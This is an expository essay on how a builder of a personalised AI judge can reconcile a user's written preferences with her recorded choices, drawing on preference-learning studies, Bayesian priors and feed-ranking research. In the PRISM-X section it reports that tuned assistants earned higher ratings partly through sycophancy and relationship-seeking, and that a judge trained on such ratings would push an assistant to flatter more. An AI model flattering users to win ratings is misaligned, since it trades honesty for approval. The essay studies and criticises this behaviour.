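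This does not prove that mismatched words explain the gap. A profile averages many people's opinions, so it contains less noise than a measure of a single text, and that alone could make a relationship easier to detect. The combined text features fell between the other two measures, but the data couldn't clearly separate them from either. The profiles also describe whole models, so a judge can't use them to decide which of two answers from the same model is more factual. Finally, the comparison was exploratory, since the researchers added it after their planned test with text measures found no clear effect.

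Participants' reasons for individual choices support the same conclusion. The importance they gave an attribute when explaining a choice depended strongly on how well they thought the answer did on it (0.55) and hardly at all on the measured text features (less than 0.05). Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be accurately reporting what they perceived, without knowing that length contributed to the impression. However, participants gave both ratings together after the conversation, so some of the agreement may come from the similarity of the questions or from participants justifying a choice they had already made.

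### Requests for shorter answers

Requests about length require less interpretation than abstract priorities. Chen and colleagues scored each participant by taking the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracting the share with a request for longer ones. The weight on length was 6.16 rating points lower for each one-unit increase in this score (standard error 1.54).

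Suppose a participant asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations and never asked for longer ones. Their score is 0.2, and the predicted weight on length falls by about 1.2 points, from the average of 5.56 to around 4.3. By this estimate, someone would have to ask for shorter answers in about nine of ten conversations before the weight reached zero. That figure is an extrapolation, because few participants came close to that rate.

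People who ask for shorter answers therefore still seem to reward length, but less than others do. Ana may be one of them. If so, her instruction accurately describes how she differs from other users, but it would mislead a judge that took it as a rule to always pick the shorter answer.

The relationship also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations (3.50 points lower, standard error 1.05), so it doesn't depend on feedback that participants wrote after giving the ratings. Participants' relative priorities among the seven survey attributes added no detectable information about the weight on length, which is unsurprising because none of the attributes was about length.

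The requests are an imperfect measure, because the program missed many of them and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. Requests also depend on the answers people received. A participant who dislikes long answers may have received only short ones, and so had no reason to write "too long".

Economists can use statements that get magnitudes wrong but differences between people right. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) assume that the same personal traits affect both what people say and what they do, but not that people will do what they say. In their example, older Americans estimated their chances of working for pay in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points, but estimates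 from what people actually did were smaller. Someone who expects to stop working whatever their health still differs from someone whose plans depend on it, even if both misjudge the size of the effect.

A builder could treat Ana's sentence the same way, as a sign of how she differs from other users. To do this, the builder needs choices from other people who wrote similar instructions.

### The same person with different requests

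The weight on length also depended on the conversation. In the PRISM data, it was 1.68 points higher for controversial topics than for conversations on a subject of the participant's choice, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in the length of the request.

Other weights shifted too. Participants penalised refusals less when the topic was controversial, perhaps because they found a refusal more reasonable there.

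These differences are averages across participants, so they don't show what any one person wants in each situation. But they are large enough to make a correct statement look wrong. If Ana writes her instruction with recipes and cleaning tips in mind, and the builder tests it on questions about politics, her choices may contradict it even though she knows exactly what she wants from a cleaning tip.

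### Preferences that form during the question

All of this assumes that Ana has a preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who train models on human feedback make this assumption too easily. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- a non-attitude, where the person has no view and answers because the task requires it
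- a constructed preference, which the person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant
- a measurement artefact, such as a score from someone who misread the task
- a genuine preference, which may be strong or weak.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. The idea of constructed preferences comes from experiments in which equivalent descriptions, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, led to different choices.

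Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM. One participant saw a model answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help three times, and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100. Another participant rated a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 once and 54 the other time. The researchers suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind.

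The researchers found 44 cases where a participant's scores for an identical answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected cases with large differences, these numbers don't show how common such inconsistency is. The classification also relies on their view of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content.

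Some disagreements may simply reflect which answers were shown together. PRISM participants rated up to four opening answers side by side, so a person whose tastes hadn't changed might give a plain greeting 100 next to three failed answers and 10 next to three better greetings.

The paper's broader figure for PRISM, which counts 136 of 683 similar pairs (about 20%) as inconsistent, also needs caution. In 70 of the 136, the participant had rated different answers to the same request, and giving different answers different scores is not inconsistent.

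The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This suggests that wording can affect ratings a lot, though three pairs are a small basis for a general estimate.

Advocates of the usual approach can reply that variable choices still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They say that if a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, this is a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward for A that is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than the reward for B. A judge for that person should pick A, but with 75% confidence.

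The paper adds that what looks like a weak preference may be no preference, or a reaction to something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. It acknowledges that more elaborate models of noise could represent these cases, but a builder would still have to know which one applies. If Ana's choices depend on the order of the answers, for instance, a judge that learns to predict her choices will have learned the effect of that order.

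To tell the cases apart, the researchers recommend repeating items, rewording them and changing their order. None of these checks would detect a person who consistently uses a word in an unexpected sense. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can rate consistently, so asking them what they mean may be the only way to discover the difference.

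### A diagnosis for Ana

The builder can start by showing Ana her ten pairs again after a few weeks, with the left and right answers swapped. If she chose at random both times, she would repeat about five of her choices on average, and nine or ten only about 1% of the time. If she repeats nine, something stable guides her, though the builder doesn't yet know what. If she repeats five or six, her seven choices of the longer answer may have been luck, and there is little reason to think her instruction is wrong. If she mostly picks whichever answer is on the left, the layout has influenced her choices.

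Ten repeats can't detect a weak preference. Someone who picks A 75% of the time repeats their choice in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, and it takes 62 pairs to barely distinguish that rate from chance. A middling result should therefore make the builder less confident about Ana's choices, but it doesn't show that she has no preference.

The second test varies only length. One answer gives the kettle instructions in 25 words, and the other gives the same steps in 60 words without adding information. The builder prepares 12 such pairs on different subjects. If Ana takes the shorter answer in at least 10, which a random chooser would do about 2% of the time, she does like brevity when nothing is lost. In that case, she probably chose the longer answers in the original pairs for something they contained, and the builder should find out what it was. If she takes the longer answer in at least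 10, she seems to like length itself, despite what she wrote. If her choices divide about evenly, length alone may not matter much to her.

It is hard to lengthen an answer without making it worse, so if Ana clearly prefers the shorter answers, she may only dislike padding. But that may be what she meant by "short", and if so, a judge that counts words is measuring the wrong thing.

Next, the builder can split Ana's original choices by task. Suppose six of the ten pairs answered requests for an explanation, where she took the longer answer every time, and four answered requests for instructions, where she took it once. If the task made no difference, her seven choices of the longer answer would fall this way about 3% of the time (4 of 120 possible arrangements). The conflict would then come from a written preference that didn't say which tasks it covered, and Ana could fix it by writing "keep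 instructions short". The builder has to decide on the categories before looking at Ana's choices, because with enough ways of dividing ten pairs, one will almost certainly look meaningful by chance. A few new pairs of each kind would show whether the pattern holds.

The builder should also ask Ana what "short" means. This takes only a minute, so it could well come first. The builder shows her answers to the kettle question in 25, 80, 150 and 400 words and asks which ones are short enough. If she accepts 80 words, and most of the longer answers she chose were within that limit, her statement and her choices never conflicted, because she wants the fullest answer that still counts as short.

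If Ana sets the limit at 40 words, the builder can show her a 120-word answer that she chose and ask why. She may mention an exception, such as safety warnings, or say that she has changed her mind. The builder needs to test her explanation on new pairs, because experiments cited by Chen and colleagues show that people can give reasons for choices they never made. Suppose that no exception explains her choices, that she repeats them, that they don't depend on the task, and that she still picks the longer of two answers with the same content. Then the most likely explanation is that she has limited insight into her own preferences, and the builder can show her the results and ask whether she wants to keep the instruction.

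## Deciding which evidence to follow and combining the two

Suppose Ana sees the results and keeps her instruction, even though her recorded choices contradict it. The builder can't settle whether the instruction or the choices should guide the judge by running more tests on held-out choices, because those tests count whatever she chose as the right answer. The builder needs a reason to put one source first, or a way to use both.

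### The case for the statement

Ana endorses her statement, "keep it short and don't flatter me", in that she wrote it knowing that a system would act on it. When she picked the longer answer in seven pairs, she was only saying which answer she liked better, and nobody asked her whether future answers should resemble the ones she picked.

She can also read the sentence and change it in one edit, whereas she can correct a judge that learned from her choices only by making more choices.

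However, people can endorse a written preference because it describes someone they would like to be. Ana may think of herself as a busy reader who only wants the facts, and still be worse off with a judge that rejects the explanations she enjoys. Reading the preference also doesn't tell her how a judge will apply it, since two judges with the same principles can give different verdicts.

### The case for the choices

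Ana's choices reveal preferences she never thought to write down. They also reveal trade-offs she would struggle to put into words, such as how she weighs length against safety warnings.

However, a choice can only reflect what Ana can see when she makes it. If an answer praises her business plan, she enjoys the praise immediately, but the harm comes months later, when the plan fails. Her choices also reflect every influence on her, including any she would rather resist.

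The *PRISM-X* experiment shows how this can happen. Besides collecting ratings, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the assistants' conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant agreeing excessively, giving unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences.

| Trait | Difference between tuned and untuned models (1–10 scale) | Rating points (0–100) for each extra point of the trait |
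|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect |

The right-hand column adjusts for length and for the other traits. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the tuned models' higher ratings: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. The largest part came from specificity, which Ana would probably welcome, but a good part came from something she asked not to receive.

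These are associations, and they depend on how GPT-5.4 classified sycophancy. The experiment didn't follow participants afterwards, so it doesn't show that the flattery harmed them. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophancy made people behave less prosocially and relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment.

If a developer trained an assistant using a judge that had learned from such ratings, the assistant would flatter more, and users would then choose between more flattering answers.

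### When people take more than they want

Companies that run online platforms face the same problem on a larger scale, because they mostly learn what users want from what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want a refill, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

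Their mathematical model splits a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos.

- While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v on average. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q.
- Each item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user takes the next item without thinking about it.

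The expected net benefit of a session to the reflective side is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the reflective side wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away altogether.

The table shows three kinds of content with v = 3 and W = 1.

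| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 12 |

Both changes triple session length, but one triples the benefit and the other removes it. A company that measures only length can't tell them apart. If p rose above 0.8 in the second row, the user would suddenly quit after a period of heavy use.

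In this model, people's behaviour is sometimes a good guide to what benefits them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very hard to stop and all of it has roughly equal value. They also describe a failure without impulsiveness, in which people spend longer on content because it takes longer to give them what they came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done, which is similar to Ana's worry about long answers.

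The model shows what could happen, but not how often. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment counts too would calculate the benefit differently. Comparing two answers also differs from scrolling, because Ana has to stop and decide each time.

### Ranking posts by what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to test whether users valued what its engagement-based ranking showed them. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, among other things,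 whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Readers rated the tweets picked for engagement only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated the political ones 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), and the political ones expressed more hostility (0.24) towards the author's political opponents, who could be on the reader's own side.

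The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by their answers, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based selection, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

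Following what people say therefore has its own bias. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. This improvement came from the researchers' view of what a good feed contains, which is a third source of guidance alongside users' statements and behaviour. Northwestern University (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers also chose the aim. Their feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and reduced exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform.

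The re-ranking by Milli and colleagues was exploratory. Nobody used the new feed, and an engagement-based ranking had already selected about half of the tweets in it.

In the study, participants stated their preferences by judging particular tweets after reading them, which is closer to Ana's ten comparisons than to her written instruction. The study is therefore evidence against learning from clicks and viewing time, but it provides little evidence about whether deliberate comparisons are better or worse than written principles.

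*PRISM-X* gives builders another reason to keep deliberate judgements separate from other behaviour. Participants' ratings and the prices they said they would pay indicated the same favourite assistant 72.3% of the time. Behavioural signals, such as which assistant someone wrote to first, agreed with these explicit measures only about 30–39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four assistants. A judge for Ana should probably learn from her comparisons and ignore how long she spends reading. But the sycophancy results came from deliberate ratings, so this alone won't stop the judge from learning to favour flattery.

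### Using the statement as a starting point

For a preference such as length, the builder can combine the two sources. Ana's statement can supply a prior, an estimate of her weight on length before the judge has any data on her choices. Her choices then update that estimate.

Suppose the builder takes "keep it short" to mean a weight of −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Ana would then have a 31% chance of picking the longer answer, with a plausible range of 12% to 59%. Her ten choices alone gave an estimated weight of 0.85, but that estimate was uncertain enough that she might have no preference about length.

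The calculation is the same one that combined her choices with other users' average. Each estimate counts in proportion to one over its variance, which is 1/0.6² ≈ 2.78 for the statement and 2.1 for the ten choices:

w = (2.78 × (−0.8) + 2.1 × 0.85) / (2.78 + 2.1) ≈ −0.09.

Ana now has a 48% chance of picking the longer answer, so the judge should call the kettle pair nearly a tie, or ask her. If she makes 40 choices and picks the longer answer in 28, the choices count for 8.4 instead of 2.1. The weight rises to about +0.44, which gives her a 61% chance of picking the longer answer. Even then, the 95% range for that chance is 46% to 74%.

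The standard deviation of 0.6 is an assumption about how far a statement like Ana's tends to be from a person's actual weight. With this value, her statement counts as much as about 13 choices. The table shows the results for other values.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Choices the statement is worth | Weight after 10 choices | Weight after 40 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
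| 0.6 | 13 | −0.09 | +0.44 |
| 1.2 | 3 | +0.44 | +0.72 |

With ten choices, the builder's trust in the statement determines which answer wins, so the number representing that trust shouldn't be an unexamined default. A builder with enough data could estimate it by measuring how much the weights vary among other people who wrote similar instructions.

The same data would also give an average weight to use in place of −0.8. In PRISM, people who asked for shorter answers still seemed to favour longer ones, only less than others did. A prior based on people like them might start above zero, and the judge would then predict that Ana, who asked for short answers, will choose long ones. This might predict her choices better, but it treats her request as evidence about her behaviour rather than as an instruction. A builder who used this prior would already have decided that her choices override what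 she wrote.

The calculation also assumes that Ana's instruction and her choices are separate pieces of evidence. If she wrote the instruction after looking back over the ten pairs, the judge would count some of the evidence twice.

### Statements that choices shouldn't override

Enough choices will outweigh any prior of this kind. That is reasonable for length, but it defeats the purpose of "don't flatter me", which is meant to protect Ana from her own tendency to pick flattering answers. If the judge used the same prior for flattery and Ana picked the flattering answer 70% of the time, it would start to favour flattery after about 13 choices.

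The alternative is a binding limit, which the judge applies before it considers any weights. If exactly one answer flatters Ana, the judge chooses the other, no matter how many flattering answers she has picked before. If both answers flatter her or neither does, the judge decides by the weights.

Binding limits suit instructions where a single lapse could do serious harm, such as a food allergy, and goals people want help sticking to. They work badly for most style preferences because they allow no trade-offs. If a user rules out flattery, an excellent answer with one compliment would lose to a poor answer without one. If the judge misinterprets "flattery", it will also apply that mistake every time, and no number of choices by the user will correct it.

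A personal constitution should therefore contain few binding limits, and they should be worded narrowly. The builder can't tell from the wording alone whether Ana meant a rule as a binding limit, since "keep it short" and "don't flatter me" are both phrased as commands. But the builder can easily ask her, "If you keep picking answers that break this rule, should we relax it?"

### Editing what a model has inferred

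Ana's statement can also come after her choices. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a model describes in sentences what it has inferred from a person's choices, and the person corrects the description.

The method first finds a set of dimensions on which people might differ.

1. A program samples pairs of options, such as films, and includes both similar and dissimilar pairs.
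2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. It condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions. For films, one is "emotional depth", with a description of each end of the scale.
4. The model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores.
5. The program finds the direction in the options' embeddings that best matches each dimension's scores.

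The user then repeatedly chooses between two options. After each choice, the screen shows what the model would infer about the three dimensions on which the options differ most, such as that the user loves emotional depth. In one version, the user keeps or removes each inference. In the other, the user can change its level on a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

These edits become a prior. The program chooses the weights θ that minimise

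−Σₜ log P(choice t | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first part measures how badly the weights fit the choices, and the second discourages large weights. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the values that the user's edits imply, with a strength of μ. For Ana, with length as the only dimension, θ̄ would be −0.8, μ would be 2.78 and λ would be 0. Minimising the formula directly gives a weight of −0.04 after ten choices and +0.46 after forty, close to the figures from the simpler calculation.

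Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people who chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows how much each step improved predictions of held-out choices.

| Change | Moral dilemmas (points) | Films (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding edits: keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
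| Adding edits: choose a level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In three of the four tests, people's stated preferences helped to predict their choices. The edits helped most after the first few choices and mattered less as people made more, as one would expect of a prior. The researchers had made the prior too strong in the dilemmas experiment, and their later analysis, which the table reports, mostly favoured a weaker one.

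In all four tests, people preferred the summaries that included their edits. This was true even in the films test where the edits didn't improve predictions, so a user's approval of a profile is poor evidence that it predicts better. Approval may still be a reason to use the profile if the aim is a judge whose standards the user accepts.

The method's use for judging AI answers is less certain. It found 15 dimensions for such answers, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but they captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. The researchers didn't test these 15 dimensions with users. Participants edited sentences that a model had proposed, so the study doesn't show how well principles they wrote themselves would have worked.

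### Inferred profiles and self-reports at work

Another experiment, reported in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, compared inferred profiles directly with self-reports. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) asked 20 employees of a large organisation to supply 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats. A language model searched these for evidence of traits such as talkativeness. It then rated how well 92 questionnaire statements described each employee, with excerpts to support each rating. The employees rated themselves on the same statements.

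A model then wrote replies in each employee's name for ten workplace situations. The employees ranked three versions without knowing how the model had produced them.

| Information behind the reply | Ranked first | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred profile and excerpts from past messages | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| The situation only | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| Self-report | 25.0% | 2.95 |

The inferred profile clearly beat the self-report in the rankings. Its lead over the replies with no personal information was not significant in the rankings and only just significant in the ratings.

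The model also saw excerpts from the person's messages when it used the inferred profile, so this result may not show that behaviour is a better guide than statements. The excerpts alone may have made those replies sound more like the person. The self-report consisted of questionnaire ratings, so the employees could not describe their style in their own words.

The employees also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Ten tended to prefer the inferred profile, four the generic replies and two the self-report, while four had no clear preference. One said a wrong profile was like an ill-fitting mask, which is more uncomfortable than a generic one. A builder who isn't confident about Ana's profile may therefore do better with no personalisation.

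The employees' reviews of their profiles are more useful for settling conflicts. In these reviews, employees saw the model's ratings next to their own and could read the evidence. They moved towards the model's view in about 18% of 411 reviews, adopting its rating in 31 and choosing something in between in 42. In another 142, they kept their own rating over the model's.

Some employees had forgotten things they had done, and others realised that they had rated an ideal version of themselves. But the model was also wrong in ways that only they could explain, for example when someone talked a lot in meetings because the job required it.

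Shang and colleagues studied messages that people might send, and point out that someone who writes long emails may want short answers from an AI system. But the review itself would still work for a judge. The builder could show Ana the sentence "prefers longer answers" with three of the pairs that support it, and ask her to accept, change or reject it.

### Handling a conflict by its type

No single rule for combining written and inferred preferences suits every conflict. Once the builder has checked why Ana's statement and choices disagree, the next step depends on what they disagree about.

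| What the conflict is about | Example | What the judge should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Ana asks for short answers and picks long ones | The statement as a prior, updated by her choices |
| Accuracy | She asks for correct answers and picks a confident but wrong one | A check of the facts |
| A long-term aim | She asks for corrections to her Spanish and picks answers without them | The statement, as a binding limit |
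| Changed circumstances | She asked for detail in an old job and now picks summaries | The more recent evidence, until she confirms it |

For a matter of taste, the builder should tell Ana when her choices are about to reverse her instruction, which in the example happens after about 13 choices. She can then rewrite the instruction, make it binding or let the choices take over. People accept both written instructions and ratings of answers as ways to personalise an AI system, so most would probably not object to a judge that uses both openly.

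Accuracy isn't a preference in the same sense. Suppose Ana picks an answer because it sounds more thorough, but it recommends cleaning the kettle with vinegar and bleach, which give off toxic chlorine gas when mixed. Her choice isn't evidence that she wants dangerous advice. The judge should reject the answer on the facts, and the builder should leave the pair out when estimating how much she likes thoroughness. The judge will then match fewer of her past choices, so its pairwise accuracy will fall even though the judge has improved.

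A long-term aim needs a different check, because the benefit comes after the choice. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users about how they spent their time and compare the answers with their behaviour. The builder could ask Ana after a month whether she is glad that the judge favoured answers with corrections. If she isn't, she can drop the rule. This treatment should apply only to aims she has stated herself, because a builder who decides for her that she ought to practise Spanish is no longer following her preferences.

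The builder needs a date on every statement and choice to spot changed circumstances. Suppose Ana took the longer answer in 21 of 30 comparisons last year and in 3 of 10 this month. Counting all 40 equally gives 60% for the longer answer, but counting each of last year's choices a quarter as much gives 47%. The rate at which old choices should lose influence is another assumption, and the ten recent choices could easily come from a run of unusual requests, so the builder should ask Ana whether something has changed.

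The builder should also ask the user about an old statement rather than remove it automatically. Most *PRISM-X* participants still agreed with their statements after nearly two years, though almost half edited the text when they had the chance. If Ana rewrites her instruction, her earlier choices can't show that she is failing to follow the new version. The builder can keep those choices as weaker evidence and start a new count from the day of the change.
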